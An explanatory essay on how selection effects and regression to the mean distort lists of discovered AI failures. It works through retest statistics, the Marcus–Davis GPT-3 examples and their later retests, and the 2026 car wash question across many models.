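# Selection effects and regression to the mean in tracking discovered AI failures

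## Why some discovered failures disappear when nothing has improved

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do well on some tasks that are hard for people and badly on some that people find easy. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives the example of several 2024 models that scored about 50% on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions that a web search will not answer. The same models struggled to say whether two lines in a drawing crossed once or twice.

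People who follow AI disagree about whether jaggedness, the unevenness of a model's abilities, will last. If it is a passing stage, the failures known today should disappear as models improve, but if it is lasting, those failures should persist or new ones of the same kind should replace them. Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind take the lasting view in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), calling jaggedness "a structural property of current architectures and scaling paradigms", meaning that it comes from the way developers now design models and make them larger. Shane Legg, the company's co-founder, takes the passing view in the podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He discussed several weaknesses of current models, including poor learning of new skills over time and shaky reasoning about scenes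 and diagrams. He saw no "fundamental blockers" and expected developers to deal with all of these weaknesses over a number of years.

The positions are closer than they sound. The word "current" in the Morris sentence leaves room for a future design without the problem, and Toner, who thinks jaggedness may well continue, accepts that AI could eventually beat people at most or all things. The views differ more on what happens before then. Michael Dickens, in Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), sees AI repeatedly gaining skills over the last five years in areas where it had been useless. He thinks the natural extrapolation is that AI will soon learn what it is now bad at, though he doesn't firmly predict it. Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the phrase "jagged frontier", looks at much the same record in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* (December 2025). In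 his view, laboratories find whichever weakness is holding a system back and sometimes fix it suddenly, but each advance so far has left new gaps.

A discovered failure is a question or task that someone recorded because they saw a model get it wrong. A model that usually answers a question correctly will sometimes miss it, and a person hunting for failures writes down the miss. Some failures are therefore recorded through bad luck, and the same model will usually get them right on a second attempt. If someone lists the questions that today's model gets wrong and counts how many the next model still gets wrong, the count can fall even if the next model is no better.

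Statisticians call this a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the rule for choosing cases is related to the result. Here it takes the form of regression to the mean, in which cases picked for an extreme, noisy result tend to be less extreme when measured again. *Regression To The Mean Fallacies*, an annotated reading list, includes an example from schools. Intelligence tests in early childhood have a large error, so an elementary school that admits only extremely high scorers ends up with pupils who are much less exceptional as adults, even if none of them gets worse.

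### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software then draws one, partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A different token early in a piece of reasoning can lead to a different method and therefore a different answer.

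Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Engineers usually attribute this to rounding. The chips add up long lists of numbers in an order that can depend on how many other requests they are handling. Changing the order can change the last digits of the totals, which is enough to swap two tokens that are almost tied. Companies also change the systems behind a model's name, and most give outsiders no way to repeat a run exactly.

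*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured the variation between runs by running each setup thirty times. The setups covered twelve models and ten reasoning strategies (ways of prompting a model or searching among its partial answers) on six kinds of task. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts at once, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of paired runs, so someone who ran each once had a fair chance of ranking them wrongly. Lowering the temperature to zero did not narrow the spread of results, and for some setups the spread was wider than at 0.7.

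Potatmitis and colleagues found that differences between complete runs accounted for only about 1% of the variation in question-by-question results. Roughly a quarter of the variation remained after they allowed for the task, the question, the system, the run and the length of the output. They do not attribute that quarter to any one cause, but it would include the effect of questions that flip from right to wrong between runs. A model's total score can therefore hold fairly steady while the list of questions it misses keeps changing.

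A question's failure rate, the probability that a given model gets it wrong on one fresh attempt, describes the model's performance on that question better than a single right or wrong answer does. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a Stanford textbook, describes the result of any AI evaluation as a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. Each cell may hold either a single right or wrong result or a rate. A list of discovered failures includes only the columns where one model's row shows a miss.

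Three measures describe performance over repeated attempts. Pass@1 is the chance of being right on one attempt, pass@k the chance of being right on at least one of k attempts, and pass^k the chance of being right on all k. If a question has failure rate p and the attempts are independent, then:

- pass@1 = 1 − p
- pass@k = 1 − p^k
- pass^k = (1 − p)^k

Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, can be far higher than pass^10, the chance that all ten do. If a model fails a question 80% of the time, its pass@10 is 89% and its pass^10 is about one in ten million. If it fails 2% of the time, its pass@10 is practically 100% but its pass^10 is only 82%, so ten attempts have a nearly one in five chance of including a miss. Anyone who tries a question ten times and records a failure if any attempt misses is using pass^10 as the standard.

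### How searching selects for bad luck

Suppose someone asks a model many questions once each and keeps the ones it misses. A question with failure rate p has probability p of getting onto the list. Once there, it has probability p of failing again on a retest, meaning a new attempt at the same question by the same model. Over the whole set, then, the expected share of listed failures that recur is the average of p² divided by the average of p. If m is the mean failure rate and v is the variance of the failure rates from question to question, this share works out as

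m + v/m.

If every question has the same failure rate, v is zero and the recurrence rate is m. For example, a model that misses every kind of question 6% of the time would, on a second try, correctly answer 94% of the questions it had failed. If instead the model always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong, every failure recurs. Real models lie in between, and how much a list of failures shrinks on retesting depends on how widely the failure rates differ. Asking each question once cannot measure that spread, because a single wrong answer doesn't show whether the model usually misses the question or just happened to miss it that time.

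With more than one attempt per question it helps to assume a shape for the spread of failure rates. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a density proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

Its mean is a/(a + b). Now let the model fail k times in n attempts at some question. The probability of that result, for a given p, is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two expressions gives p^(a+k−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−k−1), which is again a Beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. The expected failure rate after seeing the result is therefore

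(a + k)/(a + b + n).

Suppose failure rates across questions follow a beta distribution with a = 0.2 and b = 1.8. The average failure rate is then 10%, with more than half of the questions below 2% and a small number much higher. If a question fails on its only attempt, its observed failure rate is 100%, but its expected failure rate is 1.2/3, or 40%, so a retest is more likely than not to succeed. After four failures in four attempts, the expected rate is 4.2/6, or 70%, and it reaches 90% only after sixteen failures in sixteen attempts.

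The same formula is a weighted average of the overall mean across questions, with weight a + b, and the observed rate, with weight n. Here a + b is 2, so with a single attempt the observed rate gets one third of the weight and the overall mean gets two thirds, which pulls the estimate toward the overall mean and accounts for the regression to the mean.

The formula also shows why the number of unreported attempts matters. If a person asked a question five times, saw one miss, and posted only the miss, the expected failure rate is 1.2/7, or 17%. The screenshot would look the same if they had asked only once, and a reader who assumed that would estimate 40%.

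### Ten thousand questions

As a simpler example, suppose a model has a 2% failure rate on each of 9,500 questions and an 80% failure rate on each of another 500. Its overall failure rate is 5.9%. One pass through all 10,000 questions should produce 590 failures, with 190 on questions the model nearly always gets right and 400 on the hard ones. The table shows the results for those 590 on a retest of the same model and then on a test of the next model, which I describe below the table.

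| Group in the first model | Questions | Failure rate | Failures found in one pass | Of these, fail on a retest | Of these, fail in the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,500 | 2% | 190 | 4 | 8 |
| Hard | 500 | 80% | 400 | 320 | 164 |
| All | 10,000 | 5.9% | 590 | 324 | 172 |

On the retest, about 324 of the 590 failures recur, so 45% disappear although the model hasn't changed. Nearly all the slips disappear, as do 80 of the failures on hard questions, because the model still gets those questions right one time in five. Meanwhile, the model misses about 266 questions that it answered correctly the first time, so its total is again about 590. Someone who retests only the original list sees 266 fewer failures but doesn't see the new ones that offset them.

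The next model in this example is no better overall. It too fails 80% of 500 hard questions and 2% of 9,500 easy ones, but only 250 of its hard questions were also hard for the first model. The other 250 were easy for the first model. About 172 of the original 590 failures persist, so 71% look fixed. Of the 418 that vanish, 266 would have vanished on a retest of the first model anyway. The other 152 vanish because different questions are now hard.

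The next model also fails 590 questions in one pass, and about 418 of these failures are new. About 236 of the new failures are on questions that are hard for the model, and the rest are slips. Someone who tracks only the old list will miss all of these new failures. The second form of the lasting view is correct here, since other failures have replaced the old ones, but the list appears to strongly support the passing view.

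A stricter entry rule helps with only part of this problem. If the list keeps only the 324 questions that the first model failed twice, almost all of them are hard, and the model fails 79% of them on a third attempt, compared with 55% before the stricter rule. But the next model still answers 59% of this shorter list correctly, because retesting the old model cannot show which questions will be hard for the new one.

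Running more attempts without a stricter rule for recording failures increases the share that disappear on retesting. If someone runs all 10,000 questions ten times and records every question the model misses at least once, the list grows to about 2,238 questions, of which 1,738 are easy. On a fresh attempt, the model answers 81% of the listed questions correctly.

The bias can also run the other way. Someone who starts a new search with every new model will find failures every time, and may take that as proof that jaggedness is lasting, even if most of the failures are slips. In Google DeepMind's interview, Legg proposes putting a candidate for artificial general intelligence (AGI, by his definition an AI that can do at least the cognitive things people typically can) through a set of standard tests, then giving a team a month or two to find any such cognitive task it fails at. A 2% slip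 rate would be enough to fail this test if a single wrong answer counted, so requiring failures to recur would bring the test much closer to what Legg wants to measure.

### Four reasons a failure can vanish

The arithmetic above isolates chance as a reason these failures disappear. Chance includes the luck of a single answer and the accident of which questions a particular model finds hard. Both make a model look worse than any other on a list of its own failures.

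When an old failure stops appearing, most people assume the model has improved generally, so that it now fails less often overall or throughout a whole area. Mollick gives the example of mathematics in One Useful Thing, where he describes ability rising quickly once weak mathematics had become an obvious obstacle. An improvement confined to one area is still real if it extends to questions nobody had complained about.

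A targeted repair fixes a published failure without fixing the weakness behind it. For instance, a developer might train a model on a few hundred versions of one famous puzzle. The line between targeted repair and real improvement is not always clear. Legg says that models learn visual reasoning when developers collect data that requires it. The same method applied to a single puzzle would be a targeted repair. The two differ in how the model does on related questions that the change did not target.

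An answer can leak into training data without anyone intending it. Someone posts a question with its solution, a developer collects the page along with other web text, and the next model is trained on it. If the model gives the old answer to a changed version of the question, for which that answer is wrong, a leak is the likely cause.

Control items help to tell these apart. They are comparable questions, chosen without regard to whether the model failed them. Chance failures are therefore not overrepresented among them, and their failure rate should stay about the same unless the models really differ. The next table adds 1,000 fresh control items of the same kind as the original 10,000. The first model should fail about 59 of them.

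| What changes | Of 590 listed failures, persist | Share that vanish | Of 1,000 control items, fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same model again) | 324 | 45% | 59 |
| Half of the hard questions move, no overall gain | 172 | 71% | 59 |
| Every failure rate halves | 162 | 73% | 30 |
| The developer repairs all 590, or their answers leak | 0 | 100% | 59 |

On the list alone, a model that has not improved (71% fixed) looks almost the same as one that fails half as often on every question (73% fixed). The control items clearly distinguish them, with 59 failures for the first model and 30 for the second. But with only 200 control items, the counts would be about 12 and 6, a difference that chance alone could produce.

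The controls also have to stay unpublished. Suppose the developer repairs the model only on the 590 listed questions, and someone then checks progress on the original 10,000. The model now misses about 266 of them, or 2.7%, so its error rate appears to have more than halved, but it still misses 5.9% of new questions of the same kind.

Control items do not distinguish repairs from leaks or show how many of the listed failures were due to chance. To account for chance, researchers can retest the original model soon after the discovery, before its developer withdraws it, and use that result as the baseline. In the example, the baseline would be 324 rather than 590. To detect repairs and leaks, they can split the list at random and publish only half. Chance and general improvement affect both halves alike, so if failures in the published half disappear faster, the difference comes from repair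 or leakage.

All of this assumes that people can write the failure as a question with a right answer, which is getting harder for the most capable models. Mollick (2026) tried Anthropic's newest public model that November and reported in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He asked it to turn a notoriously hard literature course into a website. The first version was accurate but joyless, the second resembled a children's game, and the model identified neither problem on its own. A list of short questions would show that the old errors were gone but would not capture these new problems.

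### The same effect among best results

Selection also distorts best results, but in the opposite direction. A score picked because it was the highest will tend to fall on fresh questions, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, use the term for the gap between the winning setup's score on the questions used to choose it and the performance to expect from the same tuning procedure on new data. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the overstatement in GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best on a small validation set. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's own scores showed gains of 38.8 percentage points on TREC, where the task is to sort questions by type, and 18.8 points on Banking77, where the task is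 to sort bank customers' queries. On 600 questions not used in the choice, the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2 points. With 256 validation questions, GEPA's reported gains were within 3 points of the real ones. Hu and Tang attribute part of the overstatement to regression to the mean. In their own self-improvement loops, they tested a correction much like control items, scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 questions never used for selection. This removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

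## The published failures of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and what happened on retest

OpenAI announced the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Both are long obsolete, so their errors are no guide to today's models. The case is still useful because the critics who published the failures also posted the trials behind the best-known ones, which lets anyone compare the published examples with the rest of the trials.

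### Six printed failures and 157 trials

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, described GPT-2's failures in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He typed the start of a passage and let the model continue it. GPT-2 continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and also did well with Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. Marcus then tried five places he expected to be rarer in its training text. GPT-2 got only Figueres, in Spain, right, and gave Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg. It also gave five as the total of two trophies plus one, and 24 as the number of cookies on four plates that held one each.

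Marcus found that GPT-2's answers changed wildly from one trial to the next on essentially every question he examined. Three runs of a prompt about a man from Delphi gave his likely language as Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic. A published failure therefore didn't show how often GPT-2 made that mistake. Marcus objected to selection when it made the model look better, pointing out that for every answer *The Economist* printed in its interview with GPT-2, it had left out four that were less coherent or less funny.

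Marcus thought the mistakes came from something missing in the design. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed a hybrid approach built around knowledge and reasoning, while the field was emphasizing ever-larger training sets. GPT-3 tested that view, since it had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-2 but much the same design.

Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave their verdict that August in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, printed six examples:

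- Someone with a bad cold drinks cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it. GPT-3 added, "You are now dead."
- A dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3 had the host saw the door in half.
- A lawyer's suit trousers are stained but his bathing suit is clean. GPT-3 sent him to court in the bathing suit.
- Someone asks where their clothes are, having left them at the dry cleaner's. GPT-3 replied, "I have a lot of clothes."
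- Janet wants to buy Jack a top, and Penny tells her that he has one. GPT-3 lost track of the objection.
- Someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 had him start the Cremation Association of North America.

All six published examples were failures. The full record, which Marcus and Davis posted as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, has 157 trials. They marked 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, a failure rate of 45%.

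Even 45% was higher than an ordinary user would have seen. Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be hard and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the prompts that the game answered reasonably and did not record how many they dropped. They disclosed this, called their totals "essentially meaningless" and asked other researchers not to use the collection as a benchmark.

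Summers-Stay ran 75 of the prompts twice on the same model, once at temperature zero and once at the more random 0.7, which is close to an immediate retest. On 22 of the 75 prompts, one run succeeded and the other failed. Those 22 failures are about a third of the 67 across all 150 runs.

Five of the six printed examples had a second run, and two of those runs succeeded. In one, at temperature 0.7, GPT-3 proposed taking the table apart. In the other, at temperature zero, it wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. The continuation about the founding of the Cremation Association came from the more random setting, 0.7, at which 23 of 75 trials succeeded, compared with 48 of 82 at temperature zero.

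### Whether one right answer is enough

Other people soon tried Marcus's GPT-2 examples on GPT-3. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-3 had so far handled them all well. The test differed slightly because the prompt first told GPT-3 that it was voicing Stephen Hawking and that Hawking answers clearly and correctly even when the questions are silly. The post added that Gwern Branwen, a writer with early access to GPT-3, had already done the same thing more thoroughly, with the same results.

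Gwern argued from his experiments that sampling can prove that a model has some knowledge but cannot prove that it lacks it. In *GPT-3*, he blamed most apparent failures on too little context, a badly written prompt, the way the software splits words into tokens, or an unlucky random draw. OpenAI's own paper had reported a below-chance score on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but better prompts raised the score above 70%. For questions with one right answer, Gwern also recommended generating as many as 20 answers and keeping the one to which the model gave the highest probability. That method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so it is a fair way to use a model and not just a way to hunt for a success.

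Gwern's standard, like pass@k, requires only one success, but he varies the wording as well as repeating the attempt. By that standard, a single published failure proves very little. Marcus and Davis expected this argument. Their article showed that GPT-3 got the grape juice question right when they reworded it as a choice between "dangerous" and "safe", but they replied that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reply for anyone who has to rely on the answer, and it favours pass@1 or the stricter pass^k as the standard.

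Gwern's rule also needs a limit, because one success is good evidence of knowledge only when luck is unlikely to produce it. A coin toss would get the two-option version of the grape juice question right half the time, and at least once in five tries 97% of the time. And if one success under any wording is enough to remove an item from a list of failures, the list can only get shorter as people keep trying.

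Gwern also cited the AI Dungeon step against the critics. Marcus and Davis had kept prompts that the game failed, and GPT-3 itself solved about half of them when Summers-Stay tested it. Gwern attributes the difference to the game's altered model, which had extra training on adventure stories, and to its hidden changes to the prompt. Some of the recovery was probably also chance, but nobody ran the game a second time, so we can't separate chance from the effect of the game's changes.

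### Alexander's retests and the critics' replies

In the best-known retest, *My Bet* (June 2022), Scott Alexander ran nine of the GPT-2 prompts and the six from the magazine article on the latest version of GPT-3. On the GPT-2 prompts, he marked five answers right, two doubtful and two wrong. On the magazine prompts, he marked four right, gave half a point for the lawyer prompt because GPT-3 now called the bathing suit inappropriate but perhaps excusable, and gave no points for the prompt about Jack's present.

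| Prompts | Score when published | Alexander's score, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that GPT-2 failed | 0 | 5 to 7 |
| Six that GPT-3 failed | 0 | 4.5 |

Alexander concluded that each deficiency Marcus reported "gets corrected within a year or two, in the next GPT model". "Each" was too strong, since by his own marking three of the fifteen answers were still plainly wrong, though he blamed the wording for some of them. In the GPT-2 round, he also tried similar questions to check whether OpenAI had fixed only the published ones, and found no sign that it had. That spring, *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, raised the same suspicion, reporting that a question GPT-3 used to answer with nonsense now got the same sensible answer every time.

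Marcus replied within a day or so in *What does it mean when an AI fails*. He granted that the chance of a right answer on any given example had gone up, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he thought Alexander should have tested whether the general weakness persisted, rather than rerunning the exact prompts. He said that he and Davis could still easily break the newer models. People had recently begun adding "Let's think step by step" to questions, which often improved the answers. On his first try with this phrase, Davis asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and GPT-3 answered that it would take nine months. Marcus added that other researchers had independently found the same kinds of error, and he offered to bet that he and Davis would need only a day with GPT-4 to find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

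Alexander turned the bet down because he agreed that they would find many problems, as he explained in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. So both men expected the next model to get most of the old questions right and to fail new ones. They disagreed about the cause. Marcus thought that the models had no working model of the world and that more data would not give them one. Alexander thought that this ability might grow gradually out of pattern-matching as models got larger, though he was near 50-50 on this. He gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning.

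He also asked a five-year-old the questions, and she scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. The comparison favours the child because the list was made up of questions a GPT model had failed, and none had been chosen for being hard for her.

The critics' best argument was that new failures were easy to find, which shows that a shrinking list of old failures didn't mean the weakness was gone. How much more it shows depends on how many attempts each new failure took. Davis's *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, a collection mostly from May and June 2022, gives a partial answer. He described it as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically", and said he had left out about ten right answers to variations on one story. Marcus conceded that GPT-4 might produce fewer "absolute howlers per attempt". Counting howlers per attempt on new questions for each model would have tested both men's expectations,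 but neither man did this.

### Running the whole list again

In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) ran a more informative test than Alexander did, because they reran the successes along with the failures. They gave the June 2022 version 80 prompts and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, a success rate of 50% compared with 45% in 2020. In their view, Alexander had been "tipping the scales", because someone who tests only old failures can detect improvement but not decline. The rerun also found decline. In 2020, GPT-3 had correctly worked out that six frogs, less two, plus three, makes seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

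On the six prompts from the magazine, Davis and Marcus counted three successes and Alexander counted four. Part of the difference came from random variation between runs. On the grape juice prompt, Alexander got an answer that everyone accepted, while Davis and Marcus got one suggesting that the mixture would not taste great, which they marked as flawed.

Their own comparison also has a weakness, because the 45% for 2020 pools runs at two temperatures, while the 2022 runs used only 0.7. GPT-3 had done much better on these prompts at temperature zero, so pooling raised the baseline for the new version. Matching the two lists prompt by prompt avoids this. The table covers the 74 prompts that have results at both temperatures in 2020 and a result in 2022. It groups them by GPT-3's result at temperature zero in 2020 and gives each version's number of successes at 0.7.

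| Result at temperature zero, August 2020 | Prompts | Successes at 0.7, August 2020 | Successes at 0.7, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 25 | 4 | 8 |
| Success | 45 | 18 | 28 |
| Flawed | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 74 | 23 | 37 |

Someone who retested only the 25 failures in 2022 would have found eight of them fixed. But the old version had already got four of the 25 right on its other run in 2020, so about half of the apparent improvement didn't require a new model. Someone who retested only the 45 successes would have found that 17 were now wrong and might have concluded that GPT-3 was getting worse, although the old version had got 27 of them wrong at the same temperature.

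Across all 74 prompts, successes rose from 31% to 50%. Nineteen prompts changed from failure to success and five changed from success to failure, a larger imbalance than chance would normally produce. So GPT-3 had really improved on these questions. The improvement was larger than the five points Davis and Marcus reported, but much smaller than Alexander's jump from zero to 4.5 out of six.

The estimate is rough because each figure comes from a single run, several prompts are near-duplicates, and the 2020 runs at temperature 0.7 also used a penalty on repeated words. It also depends heavily on the baseline. The new version did worse than the 2020 runs at temperature zero, with 40 successes out of 80 compared with 48.

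### Striking failures and survivor lists

Publishing only the striking failures misled readers by first making jaggedness look worse than it was, then making it seem to disappear faster than it did. In 2020, readers saw a model that wrote fluent prose but failed all six simple questions. The gap between its strengths and weaknesses was real, but those six failures made it look wider than the 157 trials did. Two years later, the same six examples became the baseline for measuring progress. Marcus and Davis had picked them because the model got them wrong, so the score started at zero and could not fall. Almost any later model would have made progress look fast.

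The effect is larger for more bizarre examples. A writer choosing among 70 failures will tend to pick the funniest, and an answer like the one about the Cremation Association is funny partly because the model rarely produces anything like it. A rerun will almost certainly produce a duller answer, and often a correct one.

Lists of what AI "still" gets wrong have the opposite bias, because the writer tries known failures on a current model and publishes only those it gets wrong again. Suppose there are ten old failures, and the new model gets each one wrong 30% of the time. If the writer tries each one once, about three will end up on the list. Those three will look like persistent weaknesses, but the model is no worse at them than at the other seven and will usually get each one right on the next try.

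The story about Jack's present is one of these surviving failures. It comes from Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis, and Marcus and Davis wrote in 2020 that it was still beyond AI language technology "nearly 50 years later". GPT-3 also failed it when Alexander ran it in 2022, suggesting that Jack would "like a bottom". But the 2020 record includes a version that Marcus and Davis marked as a success, in which Penny warns that Jack "will make you feel bad if you give him a top". In 2022 they marked another success, in which she says that he will like a book. By then GPT-3 could sometimes complete the story sensibly, but a list of surviving failures would not show this.

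A survivor list also goes out of date if its writer stops retesting. A LessWrong post from February 2025 made that complaint in its title, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. The writer can fix both problems by reporting how many old failures they retried, how many they dropped and how many attempts they made at each. In *Reports on Informal Experiments*, Davis keeps an index of his tests. By April 2025 they had moved on from lemonade and dining tables to rhyme and metre, university science problems and the body parts in AI-generated pictures. The index is good evidence that a determined tester kept finding failures in each new generation of models, but it can't show whether they were getting harder to find.

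### Simple errors in late 2026

By November 2026, expert users had largely stopped complaining about the kind of mistake that Marcus and Davis collected. Mollick assessed Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and found that its unevenness was no longer a matter of simple errors. He calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He asked it to turn a small USB keypad into a games console, a job for which he could find no public instructions. It worked out how to control the lights, knob and joystick and wrote six games, all on the first try. He and other AI models also checked a literature-course website it had made and found no major errors.

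The failures Mollick did find are harder to list. When asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, the model wrote confident readings without considering what W. H. Auden, the poet who had taught the course, said about them. Mollick could not always tell whether he was seeing a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted.

Mollick's evidence is also limited, because he set a few large projects rather than thousands of short questions and could easily have missed an error that occurs once in fifty attempts. But if he is right, Marcus and Alexander were each partly right in their 2022 argument. New failures kept appearing, as both expected, but the ones Mollick describes are lapses of taste and judgment, while Marcus had bet on failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

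## The car wash question: one run compared with ten

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four told him to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) lists the four as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and reports that the post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News.

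Four days later, Felix Wunderlich published a much larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026), for Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one service. He asked each of the 53 models the question once. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason, and 42 chose "walk". He then asked each model the question ten more times. The table groups the new answers by the model's first answer.

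| First answer | Models | New attempts | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk (wrong) | 42 | 420 | 24 | 5.7% |
| Drive (right) | 11 | 110 | 82 | 75% |
| All | 53 | 530 | 106 | 20% |

The failures were more stable than the successes. In ten more tries, 32 of the 42 models that failed at first never got the question right. Only five of the 11 models that passed at first were right all ten times, and another of the 11, Perplexity's Sonar, was wrong every time.

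The share of right answers hardly changed on the retest, going from 21% to 20%, although Wunderlich wrote that the results "got worse." He had changed the standard, from counting models that were right once (pass@1) to counting models that were right ten times out of ten (pass^10).

Sonar's first success was a fluke, and it rested on a bad argument. The argument was that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy, so driving 50 metres pollutes less. Sonar gave much the same argument in all ten later runs but concluded each time that the user should walk. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was unlucky to fail its first run, since it got six of the ten later runs right.

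Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, gave the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten runs. This suggests the question is harder for people than it looks, though some may have pressed a button without thinking. Each person answered only once, so the result doesn't show how many would get it wrong again.

### Why the failures lasted and the successes did not

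The formula for the share of failures that recur, m + v/m, also works here, with models in place of questions. The mean failure rate m is 80%, and its variance v across models is about 0.106 after allowing for the noise in ten runs. This gives an expected recurrence of 93%, close to the 94% in Wunderlich's table.

For successes, the mean is 20% and the variance is the same, so the expected recurrence is 0.2 + 0.106/0.2, or 73%, close to the actual 75%. In an average round of the retest, 2.4 of the 42 failing models got the question right and 2.8 of the 11 passing models got it wrong. Those counts are nearly equal, but they amount to about 6% of the failing models and 25% of the passing ones.

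Tracking only the 42 failures would have shown little false progress, but calling the problem solved for the 11 models that succeeded would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

These numbers are a poor guide to a failure that one person finds once in one model. When the mean failure rate is 80%, at least 80% of failures should recur no matter how the models differ, because the variance can't be negative. In the example of 10,000 questions, where the mean failure rate was only 5.9%, 45% of the failures did not recur on a retest.

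The failure had also held up in informal retests before Wunderlich ran the question. Four assistants had failed it, and many people had tried it themselves. If it had been a chance error by one model, the others would have answered correctly and the joke would probably have stopped spreading. Striking failures spread faster than dull ones, as with the GPT-3 examples, and they spread even faster when anyone can reproduce them.

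### How instructions change the answer

A failure that occurs every time under one prompt can disappear under another. Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a 100-metre version of the question 20 times with each of six sets of instructions.

| Instructions given before the question | Right out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the parked car | 6 |
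| Adviser, plus four reasoning steps | 17 |
| Adviser, steps and facts | 19 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 |

The four steps were to state the situation, the task, the action and the result. Sonnet 4.5 described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes with the steps alone, and as getting the person there in the three failures. The jump from 0 to 17 successes is far too large to be due to chance. Jo also credits the user facts with 10 percentage points and the further background with 5, but with 20 trials per condition, the differences between 17, 19 and 20 successes could easily be luck.

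In March 2026, Jo's *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* tested the adviser role and four steps on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right 20 times out of 20 and then 100 out of 100. Jo then put the same steps inside the prompt of more than 60 lines used by InterviewMate, an interview-coaching tool. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0 out of 20 with one user's profile and 6 out of 20 with another's. Jo attributes the drop to instructions that pushed the model to give its conclusion first. In one reply, it first recommended walking, then worked out that the car had to go too.

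The project began when InterviewMate answered the car wash question correctly while other assistants got it wrong. Jo later found that this success was not reproducible and probably came from a quirk of one profile.

So the failure rate depends on both the model and the prompt. A tester who changes both at once can't tell which change fixed the failure. Jo did not run Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so the perfect score doesn't show that the new model had stopped making the original mistake.

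### Signs of a leaked answer

Once a question is famous, a later model may get it right because developers fixed that particular failure or because the answer was in its training data. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky said the puzzle no longer worked because it was on Reddit and had "been learned." The article gives no test results to support this.

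Wunderlich's results largely avoid the problem. Four days is too short for a developer to collect the post, train a model on it and release that model, so the five models' perfect scores must have some other explanation.

A later poll is harder to interpret. Opper's *I want to wash my car* changed the distance to 50 yards and took one vote from each model. Of 48 votes, 31 were for walking, so the answer had clearly not reached every model. Several models had switched since February, in both directions:

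- Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had each scored 0 out of 10 and now voted to drive.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had scored 10 out of 10 and now voted to walk.
- GLM-5 had scored 8 out of 10 and also voted to walk.

Developers don't normally retrain a model they have already released under a fixed version name, so the more likely causes are the new wording, the different format and chance in a single vote. Opus 4.1 may already have been close to switching its answer. In the February answers Opper published, more than half of Opus 4.1's ten explanations for walking mention driving the car to or through the wash.

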